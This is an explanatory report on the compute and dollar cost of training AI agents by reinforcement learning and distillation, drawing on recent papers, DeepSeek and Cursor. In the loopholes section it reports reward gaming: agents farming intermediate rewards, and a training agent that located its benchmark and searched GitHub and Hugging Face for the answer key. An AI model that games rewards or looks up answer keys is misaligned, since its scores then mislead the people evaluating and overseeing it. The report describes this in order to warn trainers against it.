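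Some tasks need many details at once, which a search or summary may not bring together. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to divide documents among copies of itself, each with an 8,000-token context. At 320,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on OOLONG-synth, a test of combining information across a document, nearly matching GPT-5.4 with a million-token window (47.9%). On RULER, it scored 85.8%, against 95.4% for GPT-5.4. The fine-tuned model still found individual facts perfectly at 320,000 tokens, but its score for identifying the most common words in the document fell to 18% because each copy passed on only part of its count.

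Delegation can also cost more than it saves if the model hasn't learned when to stop. When Sandlund gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools without training it to use them, it created so many copies of itself that it spent $300 on a 100-question test. A team considering short windows should therefore compare total tokens and tool calls per solved task, including every summary and branch, with those of a long-window agent on the same tasks.

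## Getting more learning from each attempt

The methods so far make each rollout cheaper. A team can also save money if the model learns more from each rollout, because training then needs fewer of them. In the example run, a rollout costs $0.57 and ends in a single result, a pass or a failure.

### How little a pass or a failure reveals

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

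$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%, however long the rollout is. At 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, because almost every attempt fails and a failure is no surprise.

GRPO loses more, since a group with identical results gives no signal at all. The last column divides the $4.58 cost of eight rollouts by the share of groups with mixed results:

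| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of 8 with identical results | Cost per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% | $59 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% | $14 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% | $8 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 6% | $5 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1% | $5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 43% | $8 |

The results of all 512,000 rollouts carry at most 64 kilobytes of information, and only about 5 kilobytes if 1% of them pass. Longer tasks provide even less information per dollar, because a million-token rollout would cost about $26 and still return at most one bit.

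In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pre-training. Picking one token out of the 100,000 or so that GPT-4 uses takes about 16 bits. Late in pre-training, the model can already predict most of the text, so he estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits. A reasoning problem with a 10,000-token answer gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task with a million output tokens gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in internet text is of little use.

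The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on that last point. Pre-training provides many bits about predicting text, while reinforcement learning provides a few bits about succeeding at the task. The essay's evidence is that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts grades every token but works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of data. The explanation is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, though it fits the fact that reinforcement learning can bring large gains within a few hundred updates, but only when the base model can already solve some of the tasks.

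### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord moves from information to measured results. His argument has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful. In the pair of Claude models he compares, the reasoning model did slightly better at equal length and much better with about 30 times as many tokens. The developer pays for those tokens every time someone uses the model.
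2. More training compute brings less than more reasoning. On OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.
3. The pattern continued after o1. Over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute from early o1 to o3, the score rose from 26% to 88%.
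4. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times as much pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth 1,000 times as much reasoning. By the ratio in step 2, the same gain would need a million times as much reinforcement learning.
5. The cheap phase is ending. Reinforcement learning was once about 1% of training compute, so ten times as much added only about 9% to the total. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for it as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

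Ord concludes that companies will soon have to rely on longer reasoning for further gains, which raises the cost of every use.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the evidence for that step is narrow because all the training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test. Ord also finds that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 for the same score, which would fit his pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. But he inferred that tenfold increase, so it can't independently confirm the pattern.

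### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, and that for tasks a model can already solve with more reasoning, adding reasoning often seems more efficient than adding training. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the inference cost burden will last.

One objection is that the figure depends on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Ord's later preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly addresses this by reproducing a version of the chart with relative compute marked. That version confirms the hundredfold range, though the data are still limited.

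Epoch AI's better objection is that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If the slope on Ord's chart doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much training instead of 10,000 times. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

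Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell by less, to about a third.

Ord is probably right that returns diminish, but his figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to budget with. His fifth step matters more to a small team than to the companies he writes about. For a developer that had also pre-trained the example model, ten times as much agent training would add about 8% to total compute, but for a team that downloaded the model, the bill would rise tenfold, from $293,000 to $2.9 million. That team has more reason to get more information from each rollout than to buy more rollouts.

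### Choosing the difficulty and length of tasks

The simplest way to get more learning from each attempt is to pick tasks the model solves about half the time. Moving from a 1% to a 30% pass rate makes a useful group about 12 times cheaper. To find such tasks, a team can run the base model eight times on each candidate. If the example run used each task ten times, it would need 6,400 tasks, and testing them this way would cost about $19,500, or 7% of the GPU bill. Pass rates rise during training, but the team can use results it already has from training to retire tasks that have become too easy.

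This filter has a drawback when success rates are high. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, where each result again carries less than 0.1 bits of information. Making an agent reliable can therefore cost as much per bit learned as training it when it rarely succeeds.

The other setting to adjust is the length of each rollout. A weak agent that has stopped making progress by turn 20 learns little from another 50 turns, but those turns still use compute. For the example model, a rollout with a third of the tokens takes 18% of the compute. KLong raised its time limit in stages for this reason, and *TurnOPD* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, cites a method called TCOD that gradually lengthens trajectories during distillation.

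### Imitating a stronger agent first

When the model solves almost no tasks, choosing tasks by difficulty helps little, and a demonstration teaches it more than another attempt. If the model had a 1% chance of producing a particular solution, seeing that solution provides $-\log_2 0.01 = 6.6$ bits of information, about 80 times the average from trying the task.

Imitation is also cheap. Tai, Zhang and colleagues, whose research agent is discussed below, used about 27,000 demonstrations totaling 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning the example model on them would take roughly 60 GPU-hours, or $160, not counting the work of producing the demonstrations. If fine-tuning raised the pass rate from 1% to 10%, each later rollout would provide almost six times as much information.

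The demonstrations cover only situations that the stronger agent got into. A student that edits the wrong file at turn 10 may reach a state that no demonstration contains, so supervised fine-tuning gives it no example of how to recover.

### Rewarding intermediate steps

Partial credit lets a trainer distinguish between failed attempts. In a bug-fixing task, the trainer could give 0.2 for reproducing the bug, 0.3 more for finding the faulty function and the rest for a fix that passes the tests. A group in which every attempt fails to fix the bug would then still produce a training signal. In theory, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

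For tasks without tests, DeepSeek scores attempts against written criteria. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained also judges the attempts, and reinforcement learning improves both its task performance and its judging. This method needs few human labels, but a model that judges its own work may overlook its errors.

Graded scores are noisy, and GRPO can amplify the noise. If two attempts score 0.80 and 0.78, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.80 and 0.30. When a judge's scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, it's safer to subtract the average of the other attempts and skip the division, which gives advantages of ±0.02 for the first pair and ±0.50 for the second.

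### Grading every token with a teacher

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses to merge its specialists, combines practice with demonstration. The teacher reads the student's own attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each position:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

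Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the student's probability for token $y$ and $\pi_T(y)$ is the teacher's. Suppose at some point the student would open another file with probability 60% and run the tests with probability 40%, while the teacher's probabilities are 10% and 90%. The divergence is $0.6\ln 6 + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75$, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the largest penalties fall on actions that the student would take often and the teacher rarely.

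Many trainers use only the token the student wrote and give it the advantage $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$. In the example, opening a file gets −1.79 and running the tests gets +0.81.

The 64-turn bug fix gets about 22,000 of these grades instead of one result. The pointless file listing at turn 1 can get a low grade even if the fix passes. The student also still learns when every attempt in a group fails.

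But the 22,000 grades overlap in what they teach. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that counting tokens can greatly overstate the useful signal, because many positions push the parameters in nearly the same direction and others reflect chance events in a single rollout.

Long agent tasks raise further problems. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on a research paper, reports that the single-token version is surprisingly brittle over long attempts. One likely reason is that after many mistakes the student reaches contexts where the teacher's next token is also a poor guide. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a large disagreement between the models may have no effect on the outcome, while the guidance that matters may be too hard for the student to follow. Its method, LENS-OPD, finds turns where guidance improves what happens later and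 concentrates the grading there. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation on several agent benchmarks.

The savings can still be large. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024, a set of mathematics problems, without using tools. This took 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, about a tenth of the 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The lab, Thinking Machines, was reproducing a recipe from the Qwen3 models.

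The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. If a team had to spend those 17,920 GPU-hours on a teacher and then distilled one student from it, the total cost would be 10% higher than for reinforcement learning alone. With two students, the total would be 40% lower than training each by reinforcement learning. The method is therefore worthwhile when a good teacher already exists or when several students share one.

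### How DeepSeek-V4 merged its specialists

DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten specialist teachers, in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, with separate ones for different amounts of reasoning. The student minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The aim is for the student to follow the coding specialist on programming tasks and the mathematics specialist on mathematics.

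This replaced the stage in which DeepSeek's previous model trained on all fields together by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4*, the developer's own report, says the new method largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed training or averaging the specialists' weights.

DeepSeek rejected the single-token grades because they made training noisy and often unstable. In the file-or-tests example, the grade is either −1.79 or +0.81, depending on which token the student writes. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the exact divergence at each position.

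Storing those probabilities for one teacher and one 131,072-token rollout would take 26 GB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek instead stores only the vector from the teacher's last layer for each token, which takes about 2 GB for a model as wide as the example, and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. It keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage and sorts the training data by teacher, so the GPUs don't have to hold all the teachers at once.

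Most of the expense comes from training the specialists before merging them. Ten specialists would cost $2.9 million if each cost as much as the example run. Grading with a teacher as large as the student adds only about 11% to the cost of a run, as calculated earlier for any extra scoring model.

### Long-MDR: three methods in one run

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images. They allowed contexts of 128,000 tokens and, by the end, 75 turns of tool use. The run had 25 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 12,800 rollouts. After supervised fine-tuning, they used three methods to learn more from this small number of rollouts.

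**Distillation warm-up.** During the first five steps, a 27-billion-parameter teacher graded the tokens of every attempt that wasn't fully correct. Each token received the advantage

$$\text{clip}\big((1-r)\,\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta),\,-2,\,2\big)$$

where $r$ is the attempt's reward, so the teacher had less influence on better attempts. The ordinary reward signal continued alongside it. In a separate ten-step test, the agent with distillation scored higher than the one without it at both checkpoints. However, its score fell between the two, even as it came closer to the teacher. Tai and colleagues therefore stopped the distillation after step 5.

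**Growing horizon.** The limit on each attempt was 25 turns for the first five steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. Rollouts took 14.8 minutes per step in the first five steps and averaged 25.3 minutes afterwards. Average tool use rose from 14.3 calls to 21.7, so most attempts ended well before the limit. The shorter limit saved little time directly, since total rollout time would have been only 9% longer if the first five steps had taken as long as the later ones.

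A run limited to 75 turns from the start did about as well at first as one limited to 25, so the longer limit didn't help early on. The 75-turn run then got worse, but the limit may not have been the cause, because that run also kept distillation on, and the 25-turn run with continued distillation got worse too.

**Restoring exploration.** Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As entropy falls, the agent's attempts at a question become more alike, so it learns little from them. A fall is harmless if the agent is settling on better behaviour, so Tai and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in entropy while answer scores did not change. When this happened, they returned to the checkpoint from step 20, added a reward for higher entropy and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy recovered, and the agent scored higher than in the original run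 from that checkpoint.

This single restart made two changes at once, so either could explain the gain. The agent also had up to 75 turns per attempt when it reached its final validation score of 42.3% on the search test BrowseComp-V³. It scored 35.7% in the formal evaluation, with 50 turns.

On six benchmarks, the finished agent beat DeepVoyager-VL, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained by imitation alone, by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The two started from different base models, so this small lead may not come from the reinforcement learning. Long-MDR's settings are reasonable to try, but a team should test each one on its own tasks before relying on it.

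### Loopholes, the teacher's limit and narrow skill

An agent can collect intermediate rewards without finishing the task. If it is rewarded for finding the faulty function, it may learn to open every file. Tai and colleagues deduct 0.10 for near-identical searches, but an agent could avoid the penalty by rewording a query without learning anything new. Keeping such adjustments small compared with the final reward limits the damage. But Tai and colleagues' reward can't go below zero, so the penalties don't affect an attempt whose answer already scored zero.

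Rewarding only the outcome doesn't prevent shortcuts either. In one training rollout, the agent had to count the life rings beside a hotel pool in a photograph. On its 30th tool call, a search, the agent found the benchmark the question came from. It then looked for the answer on GitHub and Hugging Face, and tried again at calls 56 to 59. At calls 74 and 75 it identified a likely hotel, and it answered correctly. All 75 calls shared one advantage, so looking for the answer key got as much credit as the search that found the hotel. The team blocked such pages during the formal evaluation, and they should be blocked during training too.

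Distillation has the same limit as imitation, because its loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. A team can apply reinforcement learning to the student after distillation, as in Long-MDR, or to the teachers, as DeepSeek did. Using another company's model as the teacher can also raise legal questions.

The skills may also be narrow. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the trained tasks and less improvement elsewhere. His example is DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that the gains are uneven, but argues that pre-training seems to generalise better only because its text covers so many tasks. On either view, a team that saves money by training on a narrow set of well-chosen tasks should expect a narrower agent, and needs to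 test it on other tasks to find out how narrow it is.

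## Checking a claim that an agent was trained cheaply

A developer could truthfully quote very different prices for the example run. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $214,000. At $2.74, with sandboxes and 6,400 tasks bought at $200 each, the bill is $1.6 million. Pre-training the base model on 33 trillion tokens at 30% utilisation would add about $15 million. Five questions explain most of such differences:

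1. Which training stages does the figure cover?
2. Who paid for the base model and for any teacher?
3. Does the figure include experiments, failed runs, staff and environments?
4. Which GPU did the developer use, and at what assumed price?
5. Did the cheaper method reach the same capability, on the same test and in the same harness?

The price comes fourth because comparing two prices means little until both cover the same work.

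### An 8-billion-parameter agent for 288 GPU-hours

In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents by reinforcement learning for about 288 GPU-hours each, or three days on four H200s. That is about $790 at the H100 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, though H200s usually cost more. They limited each attempt to 35 turns and a context of 28,672 tokens. Their method adds a second training task to GRPO, in which the model must identify which of two similar trajectories led to a given bug fix.

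They trained two different starting models, with these results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Starting model | Before RL | After GRPO | After their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B | 26.6% | 28.0% | 30.2% |

With the same compute, training produced an agent that solves 7% of the tasks from one starting model and 30% from another. Nearly all of that difference comes from another team's work, which had already trained the second model, Klear-AgentForge, as a coding agent. The 288 GPU-hours don't include that work. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 percentage points to the better agent, or 18 tasks out of 500, and some of that could be chance.

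A reader can also check whether the hours fit the published settings. With 7,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and three passes over the data, the run would have produced 168,000 rollouts, at about six GPU-seconds each. If the average rollout was half the maximum length, the cost formula implies a utilisation of about 19%, compared with 13% in the example run. Short contexts or a run that ended early could explain the difference.

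### One run and the work around it

Xu and colleagues' comparisons required at least six agent runs, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Other papers from 2026 give enough detail to compare one run with the whole study. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to recover from errors while using a computer. *More Methods, Better Agents?* tested whether agents learn more when a model also acts as its own teacher. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* varied the amount and kind of training data. *Correctness vs Efficiency* trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on reasoning and coding.

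| Study | One training run (GPU-hours) | Whole study (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 288 | at least 1,728 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 1,152 | 9,322 |
| *More Methods, Better Agents?* | 92 on average | 12,124 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 99 on average | 64,500 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 4,096 for the coding agent | over 123,000 |

These studies compare methods, so a team that wants only one good agent needs fewer runs. It still needs some experiments to choose its settings.

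Failed runs may be only a small part of the cost. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, failed runs, pilots and calibration used about 1,000 of the first 48,000 GPU-hours, and planned experiments used the rest. Testing can cost more than training. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports $16,493 in fees for commercial models, mostly to run and judge agents, while the training would cost about $3,200 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

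These GPU totals exclude salaries. Two engineers at $300,000 a year each would together cost $300,000 for six months of work, about as much as the GPUs for the example run.

Some published prices are very low because they cover only a small part of the work. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) reports a total cost of $184 for one reinforcement learning method on two benchmarks. The figure excludes discarded development runs and the final evaluation, and assumes $2.00 per hour for an H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. It therefore does far less work per hour than an H100 in weight updates, but about as much in decoding, which depends mainly on memory speed.

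### What counts as the same result

*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) is a good example of a fair comparison. It tested several ways to prepare an agent for GRPO on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. It reports how many GPU-hours each method took to complete 100 training steps and to exceed success rates of 80% and 90%. For the methods that imitate a teacher, it also counts the 10.9 GPU-hours spent collecting the teacher's demonstrations. Omitting these would greatly understate the compute that imitation needs, since a full 100-step run with the paper's own method took less than 30 GPU-hours.

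In that method, a teacher scores the student's own attempts before GRPO begins. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the 100 steps took 27.3 GPU-hours, about 8% less than the 29.6 for GRPO alone. When only the model size changed, to 1.7 billion parameters, they took 23.9 GPU-hours, about 8% more than the 22.2 for GRPO alone. These small differences are uncertain because the GPU model is unknown for some of the earlier runs.

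### DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

Two reasoning models from 2025 became well-known examples of cheap training. In *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. This covers reinforcement learning for R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, and creating fine-tuning data. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, had already taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours, 19 times as many. DeepSeek priced those at $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

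In its technical report on M1, MiniMax put the cost of three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s at $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.07 per GPU-hour. The $534,700 excludes all earlier training.

At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the same runs would cost about $403,000 and $707,000. Both companies were open about what they had counted. Comparing either figure with the full cost of another company's model is a mistake, because the full cost includes pre-training.

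### What Cursor says about Composer

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has compared the compute used for its own training with that used to pre-train its base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (Cursor, February 2026) stated that post-training had used more compute than pre-training the base model. For Composer 2, released in March, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the compute.

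These figures show that agent training can take more compute than pre-training, though in the example run it takes less than 1% as much. If Composer 2's base model was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Cursor's own three quarters of the total compute would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 370 times the example run. The token count is an assumption, but the estimate shows that small academic runs are a poor guide to the cost of training a leading coding agent.

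The shares don't show how much compute went to reinforcement learning alone. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further pre-training on code before reinforcement learning began, first at a context length of 32,000 tokens and then at 256,000. The main text gives no total in GPU-hours or dollars, so nobody outside the company can convert the percentages into a dollar cost.

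Composer 2 also shows why the second question matters. Its base is Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, so Moonshot paid for the pre-training. Cursor's launch post didn't mention the base model, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger later called a miss. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

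The benefit of Cursor's training depends on whose test results one uses:

| Test | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 65.1 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 61.7 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2's gain is 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 compared with Moonshot's own score. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 is clearly better in both comparisons. A claim that an agent matches a rival at lower cost can therefore depend as much on the harness as on the training.

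### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

Most developers don't publish the cost of the experiments behind a model. Denain and Wu estimated this cost for MiniMax, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and OpenAI by comparing each company's total spending on research compute with the cost of its final runs, including pre-training. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending before going public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each of these two companies' spending with models released one quarter later, assuming that most of the work comes before a release. They converted the compute of those models into dollars 50,000 times, with different values each time for utilisation, GPU price and any unknown FLOP counts. The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

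| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Saving if final runs cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $240 million (4.8%) |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $16 million (11.3%) |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $13 million (6.2%) |

These shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. The total still includes Hailuo's experiments, so this figure probably understates the share for the other models. Z.ai's total counts rented computing services but not the company's own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

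The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs because of debugging, failed jobs and idle time between runs, so final runs could account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, the estimates for all three companies are well below half, and only a very large error would change that conclusion.

Halving the cost of final runs alone would cut these companies' research compute bills by about 5 to 11%. A method that makes only agent training cheaper would save less, because the final runs also include pre-training. But a cheaper training method also makes experiments cheaper. If experiments that use the method account for another 30% of the bill, halving their cost would save 15 percentage points more, bringing the total to about 20 to 26%. The 30% is illustrative, because none of the three companies has published such a breakdown.

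### Why savings do not multiply

Suppose one method makes rollouts twice as fast and another makes updates five times as fast. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect a tenfold saving, but each method speeds up only its own part of the run. If part $i$ takes a share $f_i$ of the original cost and becomes $s_i$ times cheaper, the whole run becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

times cheaper. In the example run, rollouts take two thirds of the GPU-hours and updates take one third:

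| Change | Whole run becomes cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Rollouts 2 times as fast | 1.5 |
| Rollouts 10 times as fast | 2.5 |
| Updates 5 times as fast | 1.4 |
| Rollouts 2 times and updates 5 times as fast | 2.5 |
| Half as many rollouts | 2.0 |
| Half as many rollouts, each generated 2 times as fast | 3.0 |

Doubling rollout speed cuts the GPU bill from $293,000 to $195,000. Even if rollouts were free, the run would still cost a third as much as it does now. Halving the number of rollouts, as in the last row, halves the cost of both rollouts and updates, so this saving multiplies with the one from faster rollouts, provided that the agent still learns as much.

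The savings from two methods that address the same problem often overlap. Short contexts, for example, save much less when the model already uses sparse attention. A team therefore has to measure such methods together, on the same number of GPUs, rather than add up the savings from separate papers.

A saving on GPUs is also a smaller percentage of the total cost than of the GPU cost. The example run costs $1.6 million including tasks and sandboxes, and doubling rollout speed would save only 6% of that.

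### Whether developers keep the savings

A developer that halves the cost of a rollout can keep the money or buy twice as many rollouts. Cursor's record suggests that it buys more rollouts and spends more overall. A few months after Composer 1, the company built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20 times on the same pre-trained model. The training bill could have stayed the same only if each unit of training had become 20 times cheaper in that time, and none of the methods in the earlier sections has cut the cost of a whole run by nearly that much.

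Training grew again with Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 model as Composer 2. If the base model accounts for 25% of Composer 2's total compute and 15% of Composer 2.5's, Cursor's own training compute grew to about 1.9 times its previous level. Part of the increase probably went to harder training problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and the model's rollouts can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

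When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, it wrote that it had wanted to push training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". A company short of compute has a use for any it saves. Cursor then announced a larger model, trained from scratch with 10 times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported 10 to 20 times as much.

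Reinvestment also happens on a smaller scale. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one preparatory run used sequences of up to 131,000 tokens and the next used 64,000. The second run took about as long as the first, apparently because the researchers used the time they saved for more training steps.

This evidence is limited because Cursor's statements are partly marketing and the company also gained money and hardware. Its annual revenue was reportedly above $2 billion, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Cursor might have increased its spending by the same amount even if efficiency had not improved. Some of the benefit may also reach customers, since Cursor (2026) promises models that are stronger and cheaper to run, though this concerns the cost of using a model rather than training one.

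A team with a fixed goal is more likely to keep the savings. If a company needs an agent to handle one kind of support request and the agent already does so reliably, the company gains little from more rollouts. A team that has run out of tasks of the right difficulty also gains little from them. Among developers competing to build the most capable agent, a claimed saving is more likely to lead to more training than to lower spending.

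## Who can build autonomous agents when training costs fall

Cheaper training lets small teams build agents they couldn't afford before, and it lets the largest developers build better ones for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. In their model, the performance $p$ of a trained model depends on spending $i$:

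$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If agent training became ten times as efficient, the example run would cost $29,300, and many more university groups could afford it. A company that still spent $293,000 would get training that used to cost $2.9 million, and one that spent $100 million would get training that used to cost $1 billion. All of them could train better agents than before, but their ranking would stay the same. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to reach each new capability first.

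Leading developers' advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders little benefit. In lawsuits or financial trading, though, a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot.

### What the simple model leaves out

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. They relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

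Leading labs' spending on training has grown quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A team with a flat budget falls further behind these labs, even as its own agents improve.

New methods don't help every developer equally. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which replacing an older kind of network with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which makes it harder for a small team to find the next one.

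Followers have an advantage too, because they can skip experiments that a leader has already run. Final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending, so a rival that needed only the final runs would spend about a tenth as much. Two years of efficiency gains at 3 times a year would give about the same saving. Denain and Wu find mixed evidence for this advantage. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, which fits it, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have learned directly from a leader's model. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on.

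Most agent developers can download a base model and pay only for further training, so the least realistic assumption for agents is that developers use only their own models.

### From $100 million to $1 million

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

years. Published estimates of $r$ differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts it at about 3 for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale, and their main method gives 6. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or about 60, depending on how one averages the data. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research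 Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 |

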